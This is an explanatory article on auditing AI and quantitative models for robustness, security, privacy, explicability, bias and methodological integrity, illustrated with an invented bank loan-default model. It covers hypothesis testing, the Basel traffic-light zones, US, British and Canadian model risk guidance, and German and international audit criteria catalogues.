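# Model risk audits of AI systems: robustness, security, privacy, explicability, bias and methodological integrity

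## What a model risk audit is

In a model risk audit, someone outside the team that built a quantitative model examines it against stated criteria and reports findings and an opinion. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use models whose errors can cost money or hurt people. Auditors usually sort their criteria into categories, and most criteria fall into six: robustness, security, privacy, explicability, bias and methodological integrity.

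In a model risk audit, a model is a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate, a score or a decision. Models today often learn their rules from data. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a 2026 text for US banks, defines models more narrowly, as complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory. This definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theory.

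Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or is used wrongly. For example, a model that predicts defaults on personal loans very well can still do damage when someone applies it to mortgages. The Federal Reserve's definition covers only adverse financial consequences. An auditor who also examines bias or privacy needs the wider definition given here, because rejecting a creditworthy applicant harms the applicant even if the bank never notices.

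### The loan model

A bank that makes personal loans gives a concrete case. The bank and its numbers are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary.

The bank receives 50,000 applications a year for loans of about $10,000 each. For each application, a model estimates the probability that the applicant, if granted the loan, will default within a year, meaning fall 90 days or more behind on payments. The model's 25 inputs include income, existing debts, time in the current job, postcode and past repayment record, but not sex or ethnicity. The bank's developers trained it on 120,000 loans the bank granted between 2021 and 2023, each with a known outcome one year later. The model uses boosted decision trees, which means it adds together the outputs of several hundred small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it.

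The bank rejects every applicant whose estimated default probability is above 10 percent and lends to the rest. No loan officer reviews individual decisions. The bank makes about 35,000 loans a year, with an average estimated default probability of 4 percent, and each default costs it about $6,000. It never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so its repayment data cover only people it accepted.

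The model can be auditable even though nobody can read several hundred trees and see at a glance why an applicant scored 12 percent. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions, from auditability, which depends on things like documentation, traceable data and access to logs. If the bank keeps its training data, its code and a record of each decision, an auditor has evidence to examine.

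To assess methodological integrity, the auditor asks whether the data, design and testing support the performance that the bank claims. For example, the auditor checks whether the developers tested the loan model on loans that were not used to build it, and whether those borrowers resemble today's applicants. Robustness is the degree to which performance holds when inputs differ from those used to build the model, so the auditor might ask whether the estimates stay accurate if unemployment doubles. A claim of robustness must specify what the model is robust to, so *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) ties each test to a selected condition, such as corrupted inputs or a changed population. Security concerns deliberate attempts to mislead, corrupt or copy the model. For example, a broker might work out which entries on the form turn a rejection into an approval.

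Privacy concerns what an outsider can learn from the model about the people in its training data, such as whether someone with access to the scores could tell that a particular neighbour was among the 120,000 borrowers. Explicability requires that the bank can say why the model gave an applicant 12 percent and that a named person is accountable for the result. Bias is a systematic difference in outcomes or errors between groups. The auditor would check, for example, whether the model overstates the risk for women or applicants under 30. Published catalogues divide these categories differently, but each includes most of the questions.

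### Evaluation, validation, certification and management-system audits

People use the word "audit" loosely. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept the 58 that covered the surrounding system as well as the model. Nearly two thirds of those proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one.

Sources also differ on what to call auditors. If the bank hires an accounting firm to examine the loan model, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the firm an external auditor, meaning an independent party that the organisation hires. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, would call the same firm internal because it has a contract with the bank.

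*Audit*, a page from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), reproduces a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that avoids this dispute. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it fulfils the audit criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. Birhane and colleagues take a similar view, that employees can audit their own company's system if they are adequately separate from the team that built it.

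A developer's own evaluation lacks that separation. The loan model's developers evaluate it by running it on loans they held back from training and counting the errors. This is good practice, and the Federal Reserve treats such testing as a core part of development. But the developers choose the test period, the measure of error and what to write down. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) uses "evaluation" for the specific test procedure and "audit" for the formal process around it. An audit in this sense nearly always contains evaluations, but even a careful evaluation is not an audit by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) adds a third term, "verification", for confirming whether a specific claim is true, as when an auditor reruns the developers' test to check the error rate they reported.

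Validation is closer to an audit. People who did not build the model check that it works as intended for its intended use. Validators at the bank would review the design, compare predictions with actual defaults and perhaps recommend a limit on the model's use, usually before the first loan goes out. A model risk auditor may run the same tests. But validators help the bank decide whether and how to use the model, while an auditor judges it against criteria fixed in advance, with the validators' work as part of the evidence, and reports an opinion that other people may rely on. In banks, "internal audit" has a narrower meaning. According to the Federal Reserve, internal auditors would generally judge whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and effective, rather than repeat validation.

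*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes two approaches to auditing. In direct assessment, the auditor tests the model. In indirect verification, the organisation tests the model and the auditor checks the quality and truth of what it submits. The paper favours indirect verification, partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge their own testing. It also acknowledges that an auditor who only reads documents can end up approving them without real scrutiny. Both concerns are fair, but some direct testing seems justified for a model that refuses thousands of people a year.

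Certification, if it happens, comes after an audit. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines it as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) describes a process in which a certification authority carries out an audit before issuing a certificate. The procedure of Lam and colleagues also ends with the certificate, after the auditor has published the report. A certificate for the loan model would show only whether it passed, while the audit report could also show that it narrowly met its accuracy criterion and failed one on record-keeping.

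A model risk audit is probably most often confused with an audit of the organisation's management system. *Auditing of AI* (2024) notes that an audit can examine a person, an organisation or a technical system. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, applies to the organisation and lists requirements for how a company sets up, runs and improves its governance of AI. ISO (2025) has since published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that audit and certify companies against it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes, not a specific system's entry to the market. The bank could earn ISO/IEC 42001 certification with good policies, trained staff and regular reviews, even if the loan model understates defaults by half. ISO and the IAF, an association of accreditation bodies, similarly warn that the requirements of the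 older quality standard ISO 9001 apply to the management system, not to the products.

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) measured the gap between conforming to a standard and reaching high assurance. They coded a mock ISO/IEC 42001 audit of an invented company that runs autonomous vehicles, then scored the maturity of each audited practice. Of the audit entries, 89.9 percent conformed to the standard, but only 34.3 percent of those conforming entries met their baseline for high assurance. That share ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 percent under other definitions of the baseline. Because the company is invented and the scoring scale is their own, the figures illustrate a possible gap but are weak evidence about real firms. The maturity score also rests on management records, and they state that it does not replace technical testing of the system.

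### Reading a test result

Many audit tests compare an observed count with an expected one. Suppose the auditor randomly selects 1,000 of the bank's loans, all at least a year old, whose predicted default probabilities average 4 percent. If the predictions are right, about 40 of these borrowers should have defaulted, but the records show 55. Either the model underestimates the risk of default, or the sample happened to include more defaults than usual.

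The auditor begins with a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong. In this case, the null hypothesis is that the true default rate for such loans is 4 percent. Even if that is true, the number of defaults will vary from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6.2. The observed count of 55 is 15 above the expected 40, a difference of 2.4 standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Here that is the probability of 55 or more defaults, which is 0.012.

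The p-value of 1.2 percent is the probability of getting results at least this extreme if the model is sound. It is not the probability that the model is sound, which also depends on how common faulty models are.

To turn the p-value into a decision, the auditor sets a threshold before looking at the data, by convention 5 percent. With 1,000 loans this means raising the alarm at 51 defaults or more. Two kinds of error are then possible:

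| True default rate | Model's prediction | Chance of 51 or more defaults | Error the auditor can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% (correct) | 4.9% | False alarm, in 4.9% of samples |
| 5% | 4% (too low) | 46% | Missed fault, in 54% of samples |
| 6% | 4% (too low) | 90% | Missed fault, in 10% of samples |

A test can raise a false alarm about a sound model (a type I error) or miss a fault in a flawed one (a type II error). Raising the threshold to 55 defaults would reduce false alarms but miss more faults. Only more data can reduce both errors at once, so the test's power, its chance of catching a fault of a given size, deserves attention before anyone draws a sample.

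A p-value can also mislead. If 90 of 100 such models were sound and the other 10 had a true default rate of 6 percent, the test would raise about nine correct alarms and between four and five false ones. About a third of the alarms would therefore concern sound models, even though the test flags fewer than 5 percent of sound models.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range for the size of the problem. The observed default rate is 5.5 percent, with a standard error of √(0.055 × 0.945 ÷ 1,000), or 0.72 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.1 to 6.9 percent. The "95 percent" means that if auditors drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

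Whether a gap is large enough to matter is a separate question that no formula settles. Suppose the bank and the auditor agree beforehand to tolerate an understatement of up to half a percentage point, which costs up to $30 a loan at $6,000 per default. The result from 1,000 loans is statistically significant, meaning its p-value falls below the threshold, but the interval starts at 4.1 percent, so the true gap could still be within the agreed tolerance.

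Now suppose the auditor examines 100,000 loans, about three years of lending, and finds 4,200 defaults where the model predicted 4,000. The p-value is below 0.001, and the interval for the default rate runs from 4.08 to 4.32 percent. The model almost certainly understates defaults, but the error amounts to about $12 a loan, and the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

Small samples mislead in the other direction. With 100 loans and six defaults, the p-value is 0.21, and a careless auditor might write that the model passed. But a confidence interval suited to such small counts puts the true default rate between about 2 and about 13 percent, so the data are consistent with both an accurate model and one that understates defaults by a factor of three.

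All of these formulas assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession, many people lose their jobs at the same time, so the true uncertainty is wider than the calculated uncertainty.

### What the auditor delivers

An audit produces criteria, evidence, findings and an opinion, and each depends on the one before. Lam and colleagues say that criteria should be conditions an auditor can verify or observe, and precise enough to support an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets them. "The model should be accurate" is too vague. A much better criterion is "For loans at least a year old, the actual default rate exceeds the average prediction by no more than half a percentage point", though the auditor must still specify which loans count and how much certainty is required.

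ERA's *Audit evidence* reproduces the ISO definition of evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. A developer's remark that the team checked the income field for errors becomes useful once the auditor can trace it to a log or watch someone repeat the check.

A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with one criterion. For the sample of 1,000 loans, the finding would be that the estimated excess is 1.5 percentage points, three times the tolerance, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.9. This is a reason for concern and for a larger sample, but not yet proof of a breach.

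The opinion is the auditor's overall judgement across all the findings. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) also puts findings first, then conclusions, then the report, and this order suits model audits equally well. Lam and colleagues say an audit must reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. They contrast this with a risk assessment, which can end with an open list of concerns.

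Readers of an audit report also need to know who the auditors were, what they examined, what access they had and who paid them. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid.

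The audit report should also state when its opinion expires. Brundage and colleagues argue that findings should specify the conditions under which they are valid, and should no longer be relied on once a key assumption fails. They are writing about the most advanced AI systems, for which a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A loan model changes more slowly, but if the bank retrains it in March, or moves the cutoff from 10 to 12 percent, an opinion signed in February no longer describes what happens to applicants.

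## How banks manage model risk

Much of the method of model risk audits comes from banking. Banks list, test, approve and monitor their models and limit their use, a discipline they call model risk management. For 15 years, its main American text was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), or SR 11-7, written with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

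### The 2011 guidance

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together. The Federal Reserve and the OCC gave a broader explanation at the time, saying that banks were using models for more purposes and more complex products, partly because of new capital rules. Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, but SR 11-7 also covered how banks develop, use and govern their models.

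The regulators counted a model's reports as part of the model, along with its inputs and calculations. A dashboard that shows only the average default probability of 4 percent could mislead the bank's managers about the riskiest loans, even if every estimate is right.

The regulators told banks to review every model at least once a year. Validators were to have no stake in whether a model passed, and the regulators suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The board or its delegates were to approve the bank's policies annually. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them.

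None of this was formally binding, but the regulators linked several provisions to "supervisory expectations". Sullivan & Cromwell's law firm memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that this left banks unsure how supervisors would treat departures from the guidance. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the law that lets Congress review agency rules.

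### Which models matter most

The 2026 guidance covers fewer models than the 2011 guidance, which defined a model as any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates. The 2026 definition drops mathematical theories and excludes spreadsheet arithmetic, although in 2011 the regulators singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. Some spreadsheets still count as models. For example, the faulty risk model that contributed to JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012 ran on spreadsheets but applied statistical theory.

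The agencies exclude generative AI and AI agents but apply the principles to other AI models, so the loan model is within scope. A fixed rule, such as refusing everyone whose debts exceed half their income, would probably be out of scope, even if it refused as many people as the model does.

How much work a model deserves depends on its materiality, or importance. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that regulators called materiality important in SR 11-7 but didn't explain how to assess it. The Federal Reserve now bases it on exposure and purpose. Exposure is the weight a model's output carries in business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Assessing purpose requires judgement, but a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks is generally more material than one that does neither. The bank also assesses inherent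 risk, which rises with complexity, critical assumptions, poor inputs and gaps in the data. Overall model risk depends on both inherent risk and materiality.

The loan model's inherent risk is fairly high, because it combines several hundred trees and the bank has no repayment data on the people it refused. Its purpose, managing credit risk, makes it more material. Its exposure depends on the bank's size. New loans come to about $350 million a year, less than 1 percent of the assets of a $40 billion bank but 17.5 percent of those of a $2 billion bank. The same model might therefore need only a moderate review at the larger bank and very close scrutiny at the smaller one.

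A bank still keeps track of models it considers immaterial and watches for changes that would make them material. It also considers models together, because several can fail at once if they share data or assumptions. Suppose the bank's models for personal loans, credit cards and overdrafts all rely on data from years of low unemployment. Each might look like a modest risk, but a recession would expose the same weakness in all three.

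### Effective challenge and validation

Effective challenge is critical review by people who can get a model changed. The regulators said in 2011 that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Under the 2026 definition, reviewers need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. Influence is probably the hardest of these to judge from an organisation chart. The Federal Reserve suggested in 2011 that a practical sign of influence is a record of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use. An auditor can still ask for that record. If the validators have reviewed 40 models and the bank has never changed one, they lack influence unless the models were unusually good.

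The people who use a model can also challenge it, but the regulators warned in 2011 that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, the bank's loan sales team would complain quickly if the model refused too many applicants, but might not mind if it refused too few.

Validation has three components in both versions of the guidance: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the choice of data, assumptions and method, and the developers' evidence for each choice. SR 11-7 also recommended sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly to see whether the output changes by a reasonable amount. If an extra $100 of annual income moved an applicant's estimated default probability from 9 to 14 percent, a validator would want to know why. Economic theory does not predict the structure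 of a model made of several hundred decision trees. In 2026 the agencies acknowledged that, for some models, using interpretability measures or a comparison with another model may be more practical than reviewing the theory.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. One form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that was not used to develop the model and that matches its forecast horizon. The loan model predicts default within a year, so the bank has to wait until June 2026 to back-test the loans it made in June 2025. The regulators said in 2011 that testing on held-back development data is no substitute for back-testing. For models with long horizons, they recommended early-warning measures in the meantime. The bank could count how many new borrowers miss a payment in their first three months.

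The bank uses ongoing monitoring to check whether changes in products, customers or markets have made the model less reliable. If so, it may adjust or rebuild the model. SR 11-7 also told banks to analyse overrides, the cases in which staff set aside the model's answer. A high rate of overrides often means the model needs revision. The loan bank gets no such warning because no loan officer reviews the model's decisions.

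The agencies now accept that a bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before validation is complete, if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and sets suitable controls. The loan bank could, for example, use a new version only for loans under $5,000 until the validators finish.

### Inventories, vendors and internal auditors

Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired. Each entry was meant to list the model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, validation dates and the people responsible for it. The Federal Reserve now describes keeping an inventory as common industry practice, and says an effective one has enough information for the bank to understand its model risks, individually and in total. The inventory is a good place for an auditor to start. For example, if a loan model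 is listed for personal loans only, the auditor can check whether the mortgage department has been using it too.

Many banks buy models from vendors, who may refuse to share the code, the data or the method. In 2011 the regulators wanted banks to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested the product, and to have a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it. The 2026 text still recommends validating vendor models and monitoring their results, but Sullivan & Cromwell note that it does not explicitly require contingency plans. A bank's own outcome data are especially valuable when it cannot inspect the model. If the bank had bought the loan model, it could compare predicted with actual defaults without seeing the model's decision trees.

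Under SR 11-7, internal auditors were to assess a bank's management of model risk by checking that the inventory was accurate and complete, that validations happened on time, and that validators had the right incentives to report problems. Internal auditors who had done validation work were not to assess the overall framework. For the loan model, the validators would compare predicted and actual defaults, and the internal auditors would check that they had done so and that someone had acted on the result.

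### What changed in April 2026

The agencies kept most of the concepts but removed many of the specific instructions.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
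| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and culture | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Role of the board | Sets the framework; it or its delegates approve policies annually | No specific duties |
| Non-compliance | Consequences unclear | No supervisory criticism for this alone |

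Some of these changes began in 2025. In June, the Federal Reserve announced that it would drop reputational risk from its bank examinations. The OCC also told community banks that year that they did not have to validate models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies say the guidance may also be relevant to banks below the $30 billion threshold that have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. A $2 billion bank that relies on one model to lend $350 million a year might well be in this group.

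Supervisors have promised not to criticise non-compliance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. They would not criticise a bank merely for lacking a model inventory, but they could if it suffered heavy losses from a model that nobody had validated.

The OCC also rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, the kind of model the loan bank uses. The OCC had warned in it about excessive overrides and about scoring characteristics that might be discriminatory or have a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantage a protected group even if nobody intends it. It had told examiners to find out whether a bank used scoring models, review its policies and follow up on weaknesses. Lenders still have duties under laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning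 Models Factsheet* (2026) explains that these laws require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons when they refuse credit, including when they use machine learning.

### Arguments for and against the lighter approach

Expert reviewers are scarce, so it makes sense for a bank to use them where errors would do the most damage. Sullivan & Cromwell say the new treatment of materiality is intended to let banks do this more efficiently. Delay also costs money. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that SR 11-7 was designed to reduce the risk of using bad models, whereas SR 26-2 recognises the risk of not using models. Suppose a new version of the loan model would lower the default rate from 4.0 to 3.8 percent. If the bank waits a year for validation, about 70 extra defaults will cost it $420,000.

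These arguments are reasonable, but SR 11-7 was more flexible than they suggest. It already let banks match their effort to a model's risk, and an annual review could simply affirm earlier validation work. The old guidance may have been burdensome mostly because banks feared criticism from examiners, in which case the promise of no criticism matters more than the new definitions.

That promise would also worry critics of lighter supervision most. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The appeal concerned supervision in general rather than SR 26-2. American Banker objects more directly that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Its objection is mainly about generative AI, for which the OCC (2026)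 issued a separate framework to its examiners in November.

The biggest loss for auditors is probably precision. An auditor can answer yes or no when asked whether a bank has reviewed a model in the past 12 months, but not when asked whether the bank validates the model often enough for its purpose. Auditors of US banks now have to take more of their criteria from each bank's own policies, and those criteria will be easier to meet at banks with undemanding policies.

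### The Basel traffic light

Regulators can also decide in advance what should happen after each possible test result. The best-known example in banking concerns value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its trading. If the one-day value-at-risk at 99 percent is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on only 1 trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should average 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions a year.

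In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, divided the possible results into three zones. With up to four exceptions a year, the model is in the green zone and the bank faces no penalty. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, where the supervisor considers the bank's explanation and normally requires more capital. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, and the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. Under the 1996 rules, a bank calculated its required capital by multiplying its value-at-risk by at least 3. Five exceptions raised the multiplier to 3.4, and ten raised it to 4. Later versions of the rules changed the multipliers but kept the zones.

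An accurate model can leave the green zone through bad luck. If exceptions occur independently, the probability of exactly k exceptions in a year is:

P(k) = [250! ÷ (k! × (250 − k)!)] × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

For zero, one, two, three and four exceptions, this gives 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 percent, which add up to 89.2 percent. An accurate model therefore leaves the green zone with a probability of 10.8 percent, or about one year in nine. Over ten years, it has a 68 percent chance of leaving at least once. The same formula shows how well the test catches faulty models:

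| True chance of an exception each day | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.025% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A model with a true rate of 2 percent has twice as many exceptions as it should. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, its value-at-risk estimate is about 12 percent too low. Yet it stays in the green zone 44 percent of the time, so a green result is weak evidence that a model is accurate. If the green zone ended at three exceptions, only 26 percent of such models would stay in it, but 24 percent of accurate models would fall outside it.

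The graded penalties suit this uncertainty. Five exceptions are modest evidence of a fault, and they raise the capital requirement by 13 percent. An accurate model would have ten or more exceptions in only about 1 year in 4,000, so it seems fair to raise the requirement by a third and presume a fault.

The count does not reflect the size or timing of exceptions. A loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million each count as one exception. Five exceptions in one week suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets turn, but they count the same as five that are spread out. The Federal Reserve therefore recommended in 2011 that banks also check whether exceptions cluster and test other points of the loss distribution. The table assumes that exceptions are independent, so if they cluster, a model with the right average number of exceptions may leave the green zone more often than the table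 indicates. The loan model has no daily results to count, so tests of default probabilities need a different design.

### British and Canadian rules

British and Canadian supervisors now define model risk more broadly than the US agencies do. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement has applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover the identification and classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. Banks must make a senior manager responsible for the overall framework. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if they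 are not models. A complicated set of fixed lending rules could therefore get more attention in Britain than under SR 26-2.

In September 2025, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The 2017 version covered deposit-taking institutions, and the new one also covers insurers. OSFI explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model, and counts operational and reputational consequences as model risk along with financial ones. Like the US agencies, it expects institutions to do more work on riskier models.

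### What AI audits took from banking

AI audits can use much of this discipline with little change. Independent review, inventories, materiality and the comparison of predictions with outcomes suit a hospital's diagnostic model as well as a bank's loan model. A review of conceptual soundness covers much of what AI auditors call methodological integrity, and the sensitivity and stress tests in SR 11-7 cover part of robustness. Lam and colleagues favour indirect verification, in which the auditor checks the organisation's own tests, much as a bank's internal auditors do.

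Banking guidance helps much less with other audit categories. SR 11-7 told banks to protect a model's code from unapproved changes, but it did not discuss applicants who learn which answers will mislead the model. Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 covers what a model might reveal about the people in its training data.

Bank supervisors care about model risk mainly because models can harm banks. Suppose the loan model understates the default rate by one percentage point. The bank has 350 more defaults a year than it expected, which cost it $2.1 million, and outcomes analysis should reveal the problem. Suppose instead that the model leads the bank to refuse 1,000 people a year who would have repaid. If the bank set its 10 percent cutoff where it expects to break even, each repaid loan earns it about $667, so it misses out on about $670,000 a year, and this loss never appears in its repayment data.

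Those 1,000 people may have to borrow at a higher rate elsewhere, or go without a car they need for work. These harms are not part of the model's exposure or purpose, so they do not affect its materiality. If most of these people were under 30 or lived in the same few postcodes, the bank could follow every recommendation in SR 26-2 without discovering this.

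## How frameworks divide an audit into categories

Auditors use categories partly to avoid overlooking harm to loan applicants. An auditor who has to report on bias must look for it even if the bank's records show no sign of it. Categories also help divide the work, since a statistician who can compare predicted with actual defaults may know little about how attackers probe a model. And if each category has its own findings, a serious privacy leak stays visible in the report even when the model's accuracy is excellent.

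Auditors have no standard set of categories. Lam and colleagues observed in 2024 that audits for compliance and assurance lacked agreed taxonomies. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for the most advanced AI systems.

### From category to criterion

A category is too broad to test, so an auditor specifies a property, the risk if the model lacks that property, a criterion the model must meet, a metric, a threshold and the evidence needed to decide whether the model meets the criterion.

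For robustness in the loan model, the property might be that small errors on the application form rarely change the decision. The risk is that the bank refuses people only because they slightly misremembered their income. The criterion could be that understating income by 2 percent rarely turns an approval into a refusal, and the metric would be the share of all applications for which it does. The bank and the auditor set the threshold at 1 percent and agree that the whole 95 percent confidence interval must lie below it. For evidence, the auditor draws 5,000 of last year's applications at random, lowers each income by 2 percent, reruns the version of the model now in use and keeps a record of both runs. If 35 approvals become refusals, the share is 0.7 percent, with an interval from about 0.5 to 0.9 percent, so the model meets the criterion.

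The threshold is usually the hardest of these to justify. Zero would be unreasonable, because any model with a cutoff will change its decision for some applicants very close to it. But at 1 percent, up to 500 of the bank's 50,000 applicants a year could lose a loan over a trivial error. The right threshold also depends on the use. For example, developers often score machine translation from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a human translation, and Germany's 2020 standardisation roadmap for AI recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

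*A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models using Explainability Methods* (2022) sorts test results into precise numerical bands, but no model can reach what appears to be the best band for one metric, the variance inflation factor. This factor measures how well a model's other inputs predict a given input. Its formula is 1 ÷ (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the input's variation that the other inputs explain. The bands are above 5, from 1 to 5, and below 1, but R² lies between 0 and 1, so the factor is never below 1.

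### The German finance catalogue

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has written criteria for models like the bank's. Its call for tenders, *Projekt 587 TP 1* (2023), asked contractors to develop the criteria, try them on suitable cases and identify open problems. BSI published the resulting *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* in June 2025. According to a summary by the consultancy d-fine, also titled *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, the catalogue has almost 100 criteria in ten areas. Each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to laws and standards.

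Another consultancy's summary, iason's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), names the ten areas. AI security and robustness covers unusual inputs and attacks such as model theft. IT security covers conventional safeguards such as access controls. Performance includes correctness and overfitting, where a model learns accidental features of its training data. Data quality and management covers where the data came from and whether people consented to its use. Development covers documentation and the choice of model. The other five areas are monitoring, governance, human oversight, fairness and transparency.

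An auditor needs both documents and technical tests to apply these criteria. *Strategic AI governance in the financial sector* (2025), an article by the consultancy ADVISORI, gives examples. Criterion GOV-12 requires the bank to document who is responsible for the system at each stage of its life, which the auditor can check by reading the documents and interviewing the people named in them. Criterion DQM-09 covers how the system technically implements users' rights, such as the right to have personal data deleted. A written deletion policy would be weak evidence of this, so the auditor might submit a deletion request and check whether the data are deleted. For AISR-17 and AISR-18, which cover protection against model theft and manipulated outputs, the most convincing evidence is probably failed attempts at both.

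The audit starts with a questionnaire about the system's characteristics and risks, which determines how the rest proceeds. The bank can then assess itself or bring in an external auditor. Because no loan officer reviews the model's decisions, the criteria on human oversight would deserve particular attention.

The catalogue leaves its users to work out many of the steps from property to evidence. In usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), a security consultant points out that BSI does not define specific methods, thresholds or testing processes. BSI can suggest methods without prescribing any, so this need not contradict d-fine's description. Two banks could therefore meet the same fairness criterion with different metrics and very different limits, so readers learn little if an auditor reports only that the criterion is met.

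BSI's earlier *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets a baseline against which independent auditors can assess cloud-based AI services. According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, AIC4 adds AI-specific criteria to an existing catalogue of general cloud security requirements. Its areas include security and robustness, data quality, explainability and bias, but it has no separate area for human oversight or governance. Other publications cover a single category, such as the 35-page *Fairness of AI-based applications in the financial sector* (2025) from DIN, the German standards institute.

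### How other frameworks divide the same questions

The assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, has six dimensions of trustworthiness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework with its own software, has 11 principles in five areas. The table gives the closest match for each audit category.

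| Audit category | German finance catalogue | Fraunhofer | NIST | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | AI security and robustness | Reliability | Valid and reliable | Robustness |
| Security | AI security and robustness; IT security | Safety and security | Secure and resilient | Security |
| Privacy | No separate area | Data protection | Privacy-enhanced | No separate principle |
| Explicability | Transparency; governance; human oversight | Transparency; autonomy and control | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent | Explainability; transparency; accountability |
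| Bias | Fairness | Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness |
| Methodological integrity | Performance; data quality and management; development | Reliability | Valid and reliable | Reproducibility; data governance |

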